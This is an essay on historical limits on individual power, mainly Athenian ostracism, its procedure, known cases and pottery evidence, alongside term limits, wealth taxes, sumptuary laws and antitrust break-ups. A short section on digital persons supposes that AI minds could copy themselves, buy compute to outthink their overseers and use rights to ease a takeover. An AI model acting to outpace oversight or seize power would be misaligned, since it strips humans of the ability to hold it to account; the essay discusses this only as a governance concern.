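# Historical institutions that limited individual power: ostracism, term limits, wealth caps and antitrust

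## Five ways to limit a powerful person, and how to judge them

Limits on individual power are rules that stop one person from gaining or keeping more power than a community can control. Greek cities had such rules by the fifth century BC, and many countries now have them in the form of fixed terms for presidents, taxes on large fortunes and laws against monopoly. Unlike criminal law, which deals with people who have done wrong, these limits often apply to people who have broken no law but whose power is itself the worry.

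That strength can come from office, wealth, a following or skill. A general who commands for ten years straight ends up with an army that has known no other commander. A rich man can pay for campaigns, newspapers and lawyers. In June 2026 the stock-market debut of the rocket company SpaceX made its founder, Elon Musk, the world's first trillionaire. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *What Elon Musk's trillion means in real terms*, reported Forbes's estimate of $1.1 trillion and noted that $1 trillion is more than double South Africa's annual output. The comparison somewhat overstates the fortune, because it sets a stock of assets against a single year's production, and nobody can spend shares without selling or borrowing against them. Even so, private fortunes this large used to be unknown.

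Ordinary rules fail against a very powerful person because they depend on judges willing to rule against him and officials willing to carry out the ruling. Once he can bribe, frighten or outvote those people, the rules have no effect. A community can either arrange offices and property in advance so that nobody becomes too powerful for the enforcers to control, or wait until someone nearly has and then remove him. Waiting avoids restricting everyone else but risks acting too late.

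### Five methods

Temporary removal takes a person out of public life for a set time. Athens did this by ostracism, a vote that sent one man away for ten years without a charge, a trial or loss of property.

Rotation in office requires office-holders to step down after a fixed time and wait before holding the office again. At Thurii, a Greek city in southern Italy, a general had to wait five years before standing for re-election. A similar modern rule, the term limit, restricts how many terms, or how many consecutive terms, one person may serve.

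A ceiling limits how much one person may hold. A land ceiling, for example, might bar any family from owning more than fifty hectares of farmland. A wealth cap applies to everything a person owns, and amounts to a 100 per cent tax on wealth above the limit.

A recurring charge takes a share of a person's wealth at regular intervals without forbidding anything. The usual example is a wealth tax, levied on a person's total assets minus debts. Its effect depends on how fast the fortune grows. If assets return a fraction *r* each year and the tax then takes a fraction *t* of the total, the fortune shrinks only when (1 + *r*)(1 − *t*) is less than 1. At a return of 5 per cent, a tax of 2 per cent leaves growth of 2.9 per cent, and the fortune doubles in about 24 years instead of 14, if the owner spends none of it. The fortune would shrink only if the tax exceeded roughly 4.8 per cent. At ordinary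 rates, a recurring charge therefore slows accumulation but doesn't stop it as a ceiling would.

A break-up divides the organisation through which a person exercises power. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order that split Standard Oil, the company John D. Rockefeller had built, into more than thirty parts. Lawyers call such an order a structural remedy, to distinguish it from an order that regulates how a company behaves.

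### Acts, persons and organisations

Most laws limit what people do, so to convict a man of bribery, a prosecutor has to prove that he paid a bribe. Ostracism, rotation and ceilings limit what a person is or has. They require proof only that enough citizens voted against him, that his term has ended, or that he owns more than 50 hectares where that is the limit. These rules can therefore be applied before any harm occurs and without proof of intent, but they will also restrict some people who would never have done any harm.

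Some rules combine the two. A sumptuary law restricts what people may wear, eat or spend on display, often according to rank, so the same act can be legal for one person and an offence for another. *The Political Economy of Status Competition* (Desierto and Koyama, 2024) cites many such codes, including an English law of 1483 that reserved cloth-of-gold and purple silk for the king, the queen, the king's mother, his children and his brothers and sisters. A duke outside that group could not wear them, even if he could afford them.

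The other distinction is between a person and an organisation that the person controls. A limit on a person can miss whatever he runs through others. He may leave office and install a nominee, someone who holds an office or property in name while another person controls it. Nominees are usually relatives, and some Greek oligarchies restricted office-holding within families. At Cnidus a father and son could not hold office together, and only the eldest of several brothers could serve. A limit on an organisation can leave its owner's power intact. When a court order split Standard Oil, its shareholders, including Rockefeller, received shares in the successor companies. The order divided the company but took none of his fortune, which would be a failure if the aim was to make Rockefeller less powerful, but not if it was to increase competition in oil.

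### Four tests

People who say that a limit "worked" may mean quite different things by it. Four tests keep the meanings apart.

1. Endurance: the rule stayed in force.
2. Behaviour: it changed what powerful people did.
3. Outcome: the thing people feared, such as a tyranny or a monopoly, became rarer.
4. Cost: the price was bearable.

Thurii's rule did not endure. Some young officers, popular with the soldiers and scornful of the magistrates, set out to abolish the five-year wait so that generals could hold command without a break. The councillors responsible resisted at first, but gave way because they believed the rest of the constitution would survive this one change. They could not stop the changes that followed, and the officers' party set up a dynastic oligarchy, the rule of a few families.

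A limit can also last and change behaviour without delivering what its supporters promised. Sixteen US states limit how long legislators may serve, according to *Out with the Old, In with the Republicans?* (Butcher 2025), and members do leave when their time is up. Supporters also promised more competitive elections, but the earlier research that Butcher reviews found that challengers were rare in states with limits and that sitting members were safer until their last term ended. Challengers may have been waiting because they knew the seat would soon be vacant.

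Limits on powerful people burden several groups at once. The person removed loses years at home, perhaps for nothing. The community loses his ability. In Greek myth, the Argonauts sailed without Heracles, their strongest man, because he would have been too powerful for the rest of the crew. Enforcement also takes people and money. In 1427, Florence could not find citizens willing to serve on the board that enforced its sumptuary laws, as Desierto and Koyama note. A limit can also destabilize the political order it was meant to protect. The family rule at Cnidus shut so many leading men out of government that they quarrelled among themselves, and the people used the quarrel to overthrow the oligarchy.

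### Why the outcome is hard to show

Thurii became an oligarchy after it repealed the five-year wait, but that does not prove the wait had been holding oligarchy back. Ambitious officers with loyal troops, facing a council that would not stand up to them, explain both the repeal and the takeover. Such men might have taken over even if the rule had stayed in force.

Communities that adopt or keep a limit differ from those that do not, and the difference may account for what happens later. This is the selection problem, which political scientists have debated most carefully in research on treaties. States generally comply with the treaties they sign, but they also tend to sign treaties they were going to comply with anyway. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) studied the commitment that states make under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty,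 using a statistical method meant to account even for motives that cannot be observed directly. She concluded that the commitment had little power to constrain states apart from the conditions that had led them to make it. A reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), disputed the method. It also argued that a treaty can both screen, by attracting states already inclined to comply, and constrain the states that sign, so evidence of screening does not rule out constraint. That point holds whichever side is right about the statistics. Treaties bind states rather than individuals, so the parallel is loose, but the same reasoning applies to limits on powerful people.

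Suppose that ten cities adopt a rule against overmighty men and ten do not, and that over a century one of the adopters and four of the others fall to a tyrant. The gap that a historian sees is a sum of two parts:

observed gap = effect of the rule + gap that would have existed without it

The comparison shows only the sum of the rule's effect and any differences that already existed between the cities. If the adopters already had strong assemblies and citizen armies, perhaps only one of them would have fallen without the rule, in which case the rule did nothing. The comparison can also understate the rule's effect, because cities often pass such rules after a coup has nearly succeeded. If six of the ten adopters would otherwise have fallen, the rule saved five of them, but comparing them with the other cities suggests it saved only three.

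Deterrence makes a limit even harder to judge, because a general who considers seizing power but is put off by the rule leaves no trace in any chronicle. A limit that a city never uses may be a perfect deterrent or a rule nobody enforces, and an outside observer can't tell which. Frequent use is also ambiguous, since it may mean that the rule is vigorously enforced or that it deters nobody.

A cause is easier to identify when some accident changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. Desierto and Koyama found such an accident in the local outbreaks of plague that followed the Black Death. These raised survivors' incomes for reasons unrelated to a city's politics, and cities that plague had struck in the previous two decades were more likely to pass a sumptuary law. That is good evidence about why cities adopted such laws, but it doesn't show whether the laws achieved anything. For a limit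 that existed in only one city, as many ancient ones did, there may be no comparable accident to study. Even a well-established effect in one place gives only weak grounds for expecting it in another, because the conditions that made the rule work may be missing there.

### Whose fear, and whose benefit

The outcome test also requires deciding which outcome counts, because lawmakers' stated aims were not always their real ones. Lawmakers defended sumptuary laws as serving the common good, on the grounds that luxury offended God, encouraged crime and used up money that should have gone in taxes. The laws did limit people who were growing more powerful, but Desierto and Koyama argue that they chiefly protected the rank of those already on top. That aim is fairly plain in a Nuremberg ordinance of 1657, which includes the complaint that "the different classes are barely to be known apart". The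 timing also fits, since sumptuary laws were most frequent in countries at middling levels of income, where merchants and artisans had begun to afford fine clothes but could not yet easily evade the rules.

Term limits on American legislators also had both public support and a partisan motive. Voters of both parties liked them, and scandals in Congress and the state capitols gave them reason to. But the organised push came largely from Republicans, whose party had been in the minority in Congress for decades and stood to gain from any rule that removed Democratic incumbents. Only one of the founders Butcher lists for the main campaign groups was a Democrat. The evidence that Republicans hoped to benefit is stronger than the evidence that they did. They gained seats in most of the states with limits, but the gain was not statistically significant at first and became clearer only over time.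 A limit can still be useful when its backers are self-interested, and the party out of power is often the only one with a reason to propose it.

Any limit on powerful people gives some power to whoever applies it. In a Greek story, the tyrant Thrasybulus sent a herald to ask another tyrant, Periander, for advice on ruling. Periander said nothing, but walked through a field and cut off the tallest ears of corn until the field was level. The herald did not understand, but Thrasybulus understood that he should get rid of the leading men. Removing powerful people is at least as useful to a tyrant as to a democracy, because each rival he removes leaves him more dominant.

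### Digital persons

The same problem could arise in a new form with digital persons, hypothetical persons whose minds run on computers, whether uploaded humans or AIs with the standing of a person. Uploading is a long way off. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found that no method could yet record every spike of nearly every neuron in any animal's brain. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that a digital mind could copy itself exactly and quickly, and think at least thousands of times faster than a human, given enough hardware. Both need compute (computing power), which is for sale. A rich digital person could therefore turn money into cognitive power, the ability to get one's way by thinking better, faster or in more copies than others. That would strain the enforcers on whom every limit depends.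 *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) finds that six existing arrangements for holding authority to account rely on a gap in ability small enough for the overseers to evaluate what they are shown. By default digital people would have no legal protection, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, yet some of the rights that would protect them could also make a takeover easier by giving them more legitimate power.

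## Ostracism in Athens: the procedure and its record

Ostracism replaced an older Greek practice in which noble factions exiled one another. In the seventh and sixth centuries BC, leading families fought for control of their cities, and the winners drove out the losers, their relatives and their followers, with no date set for their return. The exiles looked for allies abroad, fought their way back and banished their rivals in turn. Forsdyke (2005), in *Exile, Ostracism, and Democracy*, traces this cycle in Mytilene, Megara, Samos, Corinth and Athens, and calls it the "politics of exile".

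Peisistratus, a general with a popular following, took power in Athens for good in 546 BC, at his third attempt. He ruled as a tyrant, the Greek term for a man who had seized sole rule, but he let many of his rivals stay in the city. His son Hippias turned harsh after assassins killed his brother, and he executed or banished a large number of people, according to the *Athenian Constitution*, a history probably written by one of Aristotle's students in the 330s or 320s BC. The Spartans helped expel Hippias in 510. Two nobles, Isagoras and Cleisthenes, then competed for power. Isagoras called in the Spartans again, and Cleisthenes and about seven hundred families fled. This time ordinary Athenians rose up, besieged the Spartan force until it withdrew, and brought the exiles home. In 508/7 (the Athenian year ran from summer to summer), Cleisthenes began the reforms that moved power from aristocratic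 councils to the Assembly, the open meeting of citizens.

Scholars dispute whether ostracism was one of those reforms. The *Athenian Constitution* credits Cleisthenes with the law and says his main motive was to expel Hipparchus, a relative of Peisistratus. Yet the Athenians did not expel Hipparchus until 487, some twenty years later. The German historian Beloch objected that nobody creates such a weapon and then leaves it unused for two decades, as Colin Leach recalls in a review for Classics for All. The rival date comes from a sentence by the fourth-century historian Androtion, which survives only in a later dictionary. Scholars have usually taken it to mean that the Athenians passed the law just before they used it on Hipparchus. However, in the translation that John Paul Adams of California State University, Northridge, reproduces, Androtion says only that they first "employed" it then,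 and on that reading the two accounts do not conflict.

Most scholars side with the *Athenian Constitution*. Węcowski (2022), in *Athenian ostracism and its original purpose*, blames the contradiction on careless copying or summarising of Androtion. Forsdyke adds that a gap of twenty years is not very strange, because the Athenians used ostracism so seldom afterwards. Her argument depends on the surviving list of cases being nearly complete, but the list supports her, with no secure case between 443 and about 416.

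### The procedure

The Athenians divided their official year into ten parts called prytanies. In the sixth, around January, the presiding officer asked the Assembly whether it wanted to hold an ostracism that year. Citizens voted by a show of hands, without debate and without anyone proposing a name. If the majority voted no, as it usually did, the Assembly did not vote on the question again until the following year. The question came up about seventy times between 487 and 416, and the Athenians are known to have exiled someone on nine to fifteen occasions.

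If the majority said yes, the ostracism vote followed in the eighth prytany, about two months later. The interval let tempers cool and gave politicians time to campaign, although anyone who had encouraged a vote to get rid of a rival risked being exiled himself.

For the vote, officials fenced off part of the Agora, the main square, and left ten entrances, one for each tribe of citizens. Every voter brought an ostrakon (plural ostraka), a piece of broken pottery on which he had scratched the name of the man he wanted removed, and handed it in face down. The nine archons, the chief magistrates, presided with the Council. There was no list of candidates, and nobody spoke for or against anyone. A voter who could not write had to ask someone else to write the name, so the ballot was not always secret.

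Ancient writers give two versions of the rule for a valid ostracism, both involving the number 6,000. Plutarch, writing around AD 100, says the magistrates first counted all the ostraka and declared the vote void if there were fewer than 6,000. Otherwise the man with the most votes had to leave Athens, even if most voters had named somebody else. Philochorus, an Athenian historian of the third century BC, apparently required 6,000 votes against one man. In the biggest surviving batch of ostraka, about half name the same person. If voters as a whole divided this way, a valid result needed a turnout of 6,000 under Plutarch's rule and about 12,000 under Philochorus's, out of perhaps 30,000 citizens.

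Most modern scholars agree with Plutarch that an ostracism required 6,000 votes in total. Barbato (2021), in *'For Themistocles of Phrearrhioi, on Account of Honour'*, points out that Athenian law required 6,000 voters for two other decisions, granting citizenship to a foreigner and permitting a proposal to restore a disenfranchised man's rights. The votes on the ostraka are also spread over many names, which would have made 6,000 against one man hard to reach. Węcowski replies that the Agora differed greatly from the hill where the Assembly met, and that a turnout well above 6,000 was quite possible there. He also argues that there was no threshold at all, and that Theophrastus, a pupil of Aristotle, took the figure from the Assembly of his own day. A 2023 review of Węcowski's book accepts his point about turnout but not his conclusion that there was no threshold, which requires both ancient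 versions to be wrong and a long chain of copyists to have spread the error. No source mentions an ostracism that failed for lack of votes, so the question cannot be settled from the record.

The man with the most votes had ten days to settle his affairs before leaving Athens for ten years. Philochorus mentions a later reduction to five years, which scholars generally doubt. The exile kept his citizenship and the income from his property, and his family stayed behind. Kuokkanen's *Ostracism, Inner Change and the Dynamics of Reintegration in Classical Athens* cites the argument that this arrangement was less generous than it looks, because a man with a household and land in Athens had a good deal to lose by misbehaving abroad.

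From 481/0 BC the rules restricted where an ostracized man could live, and he would permanently lose his citizenship if he broke them. The boundary ran through two capes, Geraistus on the island of Euboea and Scyllaeum in the Peloponnese, but scholars still disagree about which side of it he had to stay on. The Assembly could vote to recall him early. Several other cities had a similar vote, including Syracuse, where citizens wrote on olive leaves and the practice was called petalism.

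### The men the Athenians removed

The table follows Kuokkanen's range of nine to fifteen cases. The votes took place in late winter or spring, so an ostracism in the Athenian year 488/7 appears under 487.

| Date (BC) | Man | Who he was | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 487 | Hipparchus, son of Charmus | Relative of Peisistratus | Secure |
| 486 | Megacles, son of Hippocrates | Nephew of Cleisthenes | Secure |
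| 485 | Name unknown | A "friend of the tyrants" | Secure |
| 484 | Xanthippus, son of Ariphron | Father of Pericles | Secure; recalled early |
| 482 | Aristides, son of Lysimachus | Rival of Themistocles | Secure; recalled early |
| about 471 | Themistocles, son of Neocles | Naval strategist of the Persian war | Secure |
| about 471 | Megacles, a second time | As above | Probable |
| 461 | Cimon, son of Miltiades | General who favoured Sparta | Secure; recalled early |
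| about 460 | Alcibiades the Elder | Grandfather of the general Alcibiades | Disputed; perhaps twice |
| 471 to 457 | Menon, son of Meneclides | Former archon | Doubtful |
| 443 | Thucydides, son of Melesias | Opponent of Pericles, not the historian | Secure |
| 440s | Callias, son of Didymus | Little known | Doubtful |
| 440s or 430s | Damon, son of Damonides | Writer on music | Doubtful |
| about 416 | Hyperbolus, son of Antiphanes | Popular politician | Secure |

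Forsdyke counts ten secure cases of ostracism. Węcowski considers twelve practically certain and adds Menon and Callias as probable. They disagree because they give different weight to passing remarks. Most of the secure cases appear in ancient histories or biographies, but Menon's rests on an entry in a late dictionary, and the second exile of Megacles on a line in a courtroom speech. Pottery seldom helps, because a handful of ostraka with a man's name proves only that a few people voted against him. Other cases may have gone unrecorded, but Węcowski thinks there were few, since the comic playwright Aristophanes rarely alludes to ostracism and nobody has found an ostrakon against Cleon, the most prominent popular leader of the 420s.

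Five of the nine secure cases fall in the six years from 487 to 482. In 490 the Athenians had defeated a Persian force that landed at Marathon to put Hippias back in power. According to the *Athenian Constitution*, the first three men they ostracised were friends of the tyrants, but in the fourth year they began to remove anyone else "who seemed to be more powerful than was expedient", starting with Xanthippus. By 443 tyranny was a distant worry, and the exile of Thucydides settled a contest between politicians. He had led the opposition to Pericles, whose building programme he attacked for spending money collected from Athens's allies. Once Thucydides was gone, Pericles had no serious rival and won election as general fifteen years in a row.

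### Three exiles and two recalls

Aristides and Themistocles were rivals through the 480s. When miners struck a rich body of silver in 483/2, Themistocles wanted to spend it on warships and Aristides opposed him. Plutarch says that Themistocles spread a rumour that Aristides had done away with the courts by settling so many disputes privately, and was quietly preparing to rule alone. The Athenians ostracised Aristides in 482.

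The best-known story about ostracism is set during the vote of 482 BC. In Plutarch's *Life of Aristides*, an illiterate man who does not recognise Aristides asks him to write "Aristides" on an ostrakon. When Aristides asks what harm Aristides has done him, the man says none, but he is tired of hearing him called "The Just" everywhere. Aristides writes the name. Plutarch wrote nearly six centuries later and regarded ostracism as an outlet for envy, so the story is poor evidence for how people voted that year.

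The recall is better attested. In 480, with a Persian army marching on Athens, the Athenians voted to let the ostracised men return. Plutarch says the main reason was fear that Aristides might go over to the enemy. Aristides instead came back and fought the Persians, and Xanthippus, who was recalled by the same vote, became a general. Both were able men, and the city had done without them until it was in danger. But Aristides had opposed building the fleet that won the battle of Salamis, and he was away while the Athenians built it.

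Themistocles was the strategist behind that victory. Plutarch reports that he kept reminding the Assembly of his services and built a temple near his house to Artemis "of the best counsel", which people took as praise for himself. One surviving ostrakon against him bears the words "on account of honour". Barbato reads this either as a complaint about the honours Themistocles had already collected or as a joke that treats the ostrakon as one more award. The Athenians ostracised him around 471.

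After his ostracism, Themistocles settled in Argos and travelled around the Peloponnese. The Spartans then accused him of joining one of their leaders in treasonable dealings with Persia, and the Athenians agreed to have him arrested. He escaped to Corcyra and died in the Persian empire, still under a conviction for treason. Ostracism had removed him from the Assembly, but it left him free to deal with foreigners and did not protect him from prosecution at home.

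Cimon, a rich aristocrat and successful general, wanted friendship with Sparta. When the Spartans asked for help against a revolt of their subject population, Athens sent a force. The Spartans grew nervous of the Athenians and sent them home, the only contingent they dismissed. Plutarch describes the soldiers returning in a rage and the Athenians seizing on "a trifling pretext" to ostracise Cimon in 461. Historians have often connected the vote with Cimon's opposition to a democratic reform by the politician Ephialtes, though Barbato cites recent work that doubts whether the reform ever took place.

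Cimon did not serve the full ten years either, if the ancient accounts are right. Plutarch says that the Athenians recalled him on Pericles' proposal after they lost a battle to the Spartans at Tanagra, in about 457, and expected an invasion the next spring. The fourth-century BC historian Theopompus agrees that Cimon returned before five years were up, and explains that he represented Spartan interests in Athens and could get peace fastest. His friendship with Sparta had also been the reason for his ostracism. In practice ten years was a maximum, and a majority could shorten it whenever an exile became useful.

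### What the pottery adds

Counts of the ostraka found so far range from 10,500 to 12,000. *Die Ostraka vom Kerameikos* (Brenne 2018) catalogues 9,367 from a single district, the potters' quarter on the edge of the ancient city. Excavators found about 8,500 of these between 1966 and 1969 in an old channel of the Eridanos river, where the Athenians had used them as fill, and 4,176 of them name Megacles.

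Excavators were at first unsure that the deposit came from one vote, since fill can accumulate over years. Brenne showed that 1,014 of the pieces either fit together with another ostrakon or come from the same pot, and that matching pieces lay in different layers. Voters must have broken those pots up for the same occasion, and workmen must have dumped the pieces together. Scholars now generally date the vote to the spring of 471, which makes the deposit the main evidence that Megacles went into exile twice.

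Smaller finds can mislead about who was exiled. Among the ostraka from the potters' quarter that belong to the vote of 443, half or more name a certain Cleippides, and only about a quarter name Thucydides, who was exiled. A find from the Agora is more straightforward. *New Ostraka from the Athenian Agora* (Sickinger 2017) publishes more than 150 sherds that name only five people. The large number against Xanthippus date the group to the mid-480s, perhaps to 484, the year of his exile.

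Voters added hostile remarks to 111 of Brenne's ostraka. Several objected to Megacles' horses, an expensive aristocratic taste, and one called him "silver-loving". Another told Cimon to take his sister Elpinice and leave, apparently an accusation of incest. Others portrayed Callias, son of Cratius, as a Persian, one with a drawing of him carrying a bow. The remarks had no legal effect. Most voters wrote only a name, so the remarks are weak evidence of why the majority voted as it did, but they show what a citizen could hold against a man without having to accuse him of a crime.

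The most disputed find is a set of about 190 ostraka from a well on the north slope of the Acropolis, all against Themistocles. The archaeologist Oscar Broneer concluded from the handwriting that only fourteen people had written them. Themistocles' enemies may have prepared the ballots in bulk to hand out, or sellers may have made them for voters who could not write or were in a hurry. Either explanation would account for unused ballots in a well. Broneer may also have miscounted. Anna Missiou re-examined the letter forms and spacing and disputes his figure of fourteen.

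Some ostraka from the potters' quarter suggest that sellers, or at least helpful neighbours, wrote ballots for other voters. In his review of *Die Ostraka vom Kerameikos*, Robin Osborne mentions pieces of one pot that carry different names in what looks like the same handwriting. Someone campaigning against one man probably wouldn't have produced these. But Osborne is struck by how rarely one person wrote many ballots, and by the 886 corrections, which look like the work of people who were not used to writing and wanted to get the name right. Organised groups may well have tried to steer particular votes, but the ostraka give no sign that they usually succeeded.

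### The removal of Hyperbolus

Hyperbolus was a lamp-maker, according to his enemies, and a regular target of the comic playwrights. The Athenians ostracised him in about 416. In Plutarch's account, the real contest was between Nicias, who wanted peace with Sparta, and Alcibiades, who wanted war. Hyperbolus encouraged the vote in the hope that one of them would go. The two men saw the danger and had their combined followers write "Hyperbolus". The people felt that this made a mockery of ostracism, and they never used it again.

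Barbato does not believe the pact happened. The historian Thucydides, who lived through these events, does not mention it. He says only that the Athenians removed Hyperbolus for his wickedness and the shame he brought on the city, not from fear of his power. The pact is also absent from the surviving comedies and from a fourth-century speech that purports to come from the debate and presents the choice as between Alcibiades, Nicias and a third politician, Phaeax. It first appears in Theophrastus, about a century after the vote, and he names Phaeax as Alcibiades' partner, whereas Plutarch usually names Nicias. Barbato suspects that Theophrastus assumed fifth-century politics worked like those of his own time, when a small elite had more control.

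Forsdyke doubts the story for a different reason, arguing that two leaders could not have controlled the result when so many people voted. That objection is weaker than it looks, because the man with the most votes was ostracized even without a majority against him. Suppose 8,000 people vote, of whom 3,000 follow Nicias and 3,000 follow Alcibiades, and each group would normally vote against the other's leader. If two thirds of each group switch to Hyperbolus, he has 4,000 votes against him. Neither leader can then have more than 3,000, even if all 2,000 unattached voters pick the same one. So a pact could have worked even if a third of each group ignored it, provided each leader had thousands of followers who would take instructions. Athens had no political parties, and there is little sign that any leader had a following that large and obedient.

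Thucydides gives the whole affair a single sentence, so his silence about the alleged conspiracy is weaker evidence against it than Barbato suggests. But the story first appears a century late, with its main characters not yet settled, which makes it poor evidence that two politicians broke the institution. A simpler explanation, which requires no conspiracy, is that a great many Athenians disliked Hyperbolus. Too few ostraka survive from this vote to help settle the question.

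### Disuse, the courts and the coups

The Athenians never repealed the law. The *Athenian Constitution*, written in the late fourth century, still lists the yearly vote on whether to hold an ostracism among the Assembly's duties, although the Assembly had voted no every year since the last ostracism some ninety years earlier.

Disgust over Hyperbolus may have contributed, but it hardly explains ninety years of refusals to hold an ostracism. The historian P. J. Rhodes argues that ostracism was too blunt an instrument, and that the Athenians found a better one in the courts. Any citizen could bring a *graphe paranomon*, a prosecution for proposing an unlawful decree, and a jury heard both sides. The earliest known case dates from 415, within a year or two of the last ostracism. Prosecutors could act at any time of year, attack a particular measure and pursue several politicians in a year, whereas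 ostracism could remove only one. Juries could also impose far harsher penalties on politicians than ostracism did, including ruinous fines, confiscation, permanent exile and death.

In exchange, the Athenians gave up the ability to act against a man before he broke the law. A man who was merely too powerful had little to fear from this procedure as long as his decrees were lawful. The two dates are close, which fits Rhodes's argument but does not prove it, since the courts might have taken over the role of ostracism after it had already fallen out of use.

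By then the democracy also faced threats that did not depend on one outstanding man. A group known as the Four Hundred overthrew it in 411, and the Thirty did so again in 404, after Sparta had won the war. Ostracism could remove only one person a year, by two votes held two months apart, and only while the Assembly was free to meet and vote. Against a conspiracy with many leaders, it would have removed one and warned the rest, but nobody tried to use it. Hyperbolus, the last man the Athenians ostracised, was living on the island of Samos when oligarchic conspirators murdered him there in 411. Once in power, the Thirty went back to banishing their opponents in large numbers.

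## Did ostracism protect the democracy?

Aristotle, writing two or three generations after the Athenians last ostracized anyone, defends the practice in *Politics* as one example of how every kind of government removes people who stand out. Periander advised a fellow tyrant to cut off the tallest ears of corn, meaning the most prominent citizens. Aristotle thinks this advice also suits oligarchies, democracies and even governments that rule for the common good. He adds that states do the same to one another, as Athens did when it had a firm hold on its empire and humbled its allies Samos, Chios and Lesbos in breach of its treaties with them.

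The rich, the well-born, the virtuous and the mass of free citizens all have some claim to rule, but Aristotle points out that each claim, followed strictly, would put one person in power. If wealth gives a right to rule, a man richer than all the rest should rule the other rich men too. If the many should rule because they are stronger than the few, a man stronger than the many should replace them. So none of these claims is enough by itself. A city works because its citizens are equal enough to take turns at ruling and being ruled, and laws suit only such equals. Democracies value equality above everything else, so they ostracize men who predominate through wealth, friends or other political influence.

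Aristotle supports this with comparisons from the arts. A painter will not give a figure a foot that is out of proportion, however beautiful the foot is. A shipbuilder will not make one part of the vessel too large, and a chorus-master will not admit a singer who is louder or better than all the others. These comparisons work only if balance among the parts is what matters. Balance matters in a choir, where one loud voice spoils the sound, but much less in a war, where a better general helps everyone on his side. The comparisons also leave out the fact that in a democracy a man's fellow citizens decide whether he is too powerful, and some of them want his place.

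Aristotle sees part of this problem. He grants ostracism "a kind of political justice", but only where the man's superiority is plain. He thinks it would be better to design the city from the start so that it never needs ostracism, and he complains that cities had used it for factional ends. Later in the work he suggests that cities can avoid the need for it by giving small honours for a long time or great ones briefly, and by not giving one man several at once.

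Aristotle makes one exception, for someone so superior in virtue that the virtue and political ability of all the rest cannot compare with his. He says that banishing such a person would be wrong and ruling over him would be as absurd as claiming to rule over Zeus, so everyone should obey him gladly and make him king for life. This standard is stricter than it first appears, because Aristotle also argues that a crowd judges many things better than any single person does, much as a feast to which all the guests contribute is better than a dinner that one man provides. None of the men whom the Athenians ostracised came close to meeting it. But the exception includes no way to recognise such a person. Voters would have to judge the virtue of somebody whose political ability is far beyond theirs, and a clever would-be tyrant would claim the same superiority for himself.

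### What ostracism was for

The oldest explanation is that ostracism guarded against tyrants. According to the *Athenian Constitution*, the Athenians passed the law because they distrusted powerful men, having seen Peisistratus rise from popular leader and general to tyrant. Athens already had laws against tyranny, which carried death or banishment for life and the loss of all property, and critics see no reason to add a mild penalty for so grave a crime. This objection is weak because a court could convict a man only after he had attempted a tyranny, and by then he might control the court. Ostracism required no proof, so it could be used earlier, and voters will impose a penalty more readily if it is mild. A better objection is that no surviving fifth-century source explicitly connects ostracism with tyranny. The explanation also fits the "friends of the tyrants" ostracized in the 480s much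 better than it fits Hyperbolus.

The historians Martin Ostwald and Antony Andrewes thought that ostracism settled deadlocks over policy. Athens had no parties and no government that voters could turn out, and a speaker who lost a vote in the Assembly could come back and argue the same case again. When two leaders with nearly equal support backed incompatible policies, an ostracism let the citizens choose between them. The best evidence comes from 482, when Aristides went into exile and Athens built the fleet that he had opposed. In Plutarch's account, Aristides blocked one of Themistocles' measures and then remarked that Athens would not be safe until it threw them both into the pit. The historian de Ste Croix held a similar view. According to Colin Leach's review for Classics for All, he thought the proper target was a politician who led the opposition to the majority on some crucial matter.

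Forsdyke replies that the Assembly already existed to decide policy. An ostracism, in which voters named a man rather than a policy, was at best a clumsy way to choose between policies. Andrewes regarded the vote of about 416 as a failure because the exile of Hyperbolus did not settle the question of war or peace with Sparta. Nicias and Alcibiades were both still available as generals in 415, when Athens sent an expedition to Sicily and lost the entire force.

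Forsdyke's explanation starts with the old practice of mass exile. She argues that when ordinary Athenians brought Cleisthenes and his fellow exiles home, they took the power to exile and recall away from the elite. Ostracism made that power a regular institution. The Assembly's vote each winter on whether to hold an ostracism reminded aristocrats that the people now held this power, and the people showed their strength by using it sparingly. This explains well the features that make little sense if ostracism was purely a practical weapon, such as the great gathering in the Agora to remove a single man. Barbato objects that the argument depends on dating the law to Cleisthenes, and that the evidence for some of the elite quarrels behind it is poor. The second objection is more serious, since most scholars accept the early date.

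Barbato thinks that ostracism regulated honour. Athenians owed one another a basic respect as equal citizens, and a man could earn more by merit. An ostracism could punish someone who pursued that further respect so hard that he slighted his equals. Herodotus tells how Themistocles, when the Greeks failed to honour him after Salamis, went straight to Sparta to be honoured there. Megacles won the chariot race at Delphi in 486, soon after the Athenians had exiled him, and Pindar lamented in his victory ode that envy was the reward for fine deeds. An ostracism could also punish shameful conduct, which is how Barbato explains the exile of Hyperbolus, a case that is hard to explain under most other theories. His theory covers nearly every remark on the ostraka, from expensive horses to treason. This breadth is also a weakness, because if a man could be exiled for having too much honour or too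 little, it is hard to think of a politician whose removal would count against the theory.

In *Pruning of the People*, Salamanca (2023) argues that scholars have paid too much attention to the expulsion and too little to the exile's return. In Salamanca's view, exile was supposed to improve the man's character, while the vote taught citizens to act together as democrats. Salamanca points to the poet Hesiod's *Theogony*, in which a god who swears falsely must live apart from the others for years, and to Plato's *Laws*, which prescribes temporary exile for killing in anger. The orator Andocides also told the Athenians that exile had taught him self-control. But none of these cases was an ostracism. The god and the killer had broken a rule, and Andocides was pleading to be allowed to stay.

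The closest real case is Aristides, who worked openly with Themistocles after returning from exile. Salamanca accepts that Aristides's intentions had probably not changed and that he had only learned to be careful how he appeared to others. The Persian invasion alone gave the two rivals enough reason to cooperate. If the Athenians did exile Megacles twice, the first exile can't have reformed him to their satisfaction. Salamanca is more persuasive about the voters, who gathered in thousands near the statues of two famous tyrant-killers, though nobody can measure what they learned there.

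These theories conflict less than their supporters suggest, because people can pass a law for one reason and use it for others. The Athenians probably adopted ostracism because they feared tyrants and a return to mass exile. Once they had it, they could use it for whatever many of them held against a leading man, and the variety of complaints on the ostraka suggests that they did.

### Why the Athenians used it so seldom

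In most years the Assembly voted not to hold an ostracism. In *Athenian ostracism and its original purpose*, Węcowski explains this by comparing politicians' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. A politician might want an ostracism in order to remove a rival, but if every politician pushed for one, each would risk exile. They were better off compromising and keeping their quarrels from growing serious enough for the Assembly to vote yes. On this view, the rarity of ostracism is a sign that it succeeded in making politicians compromise.

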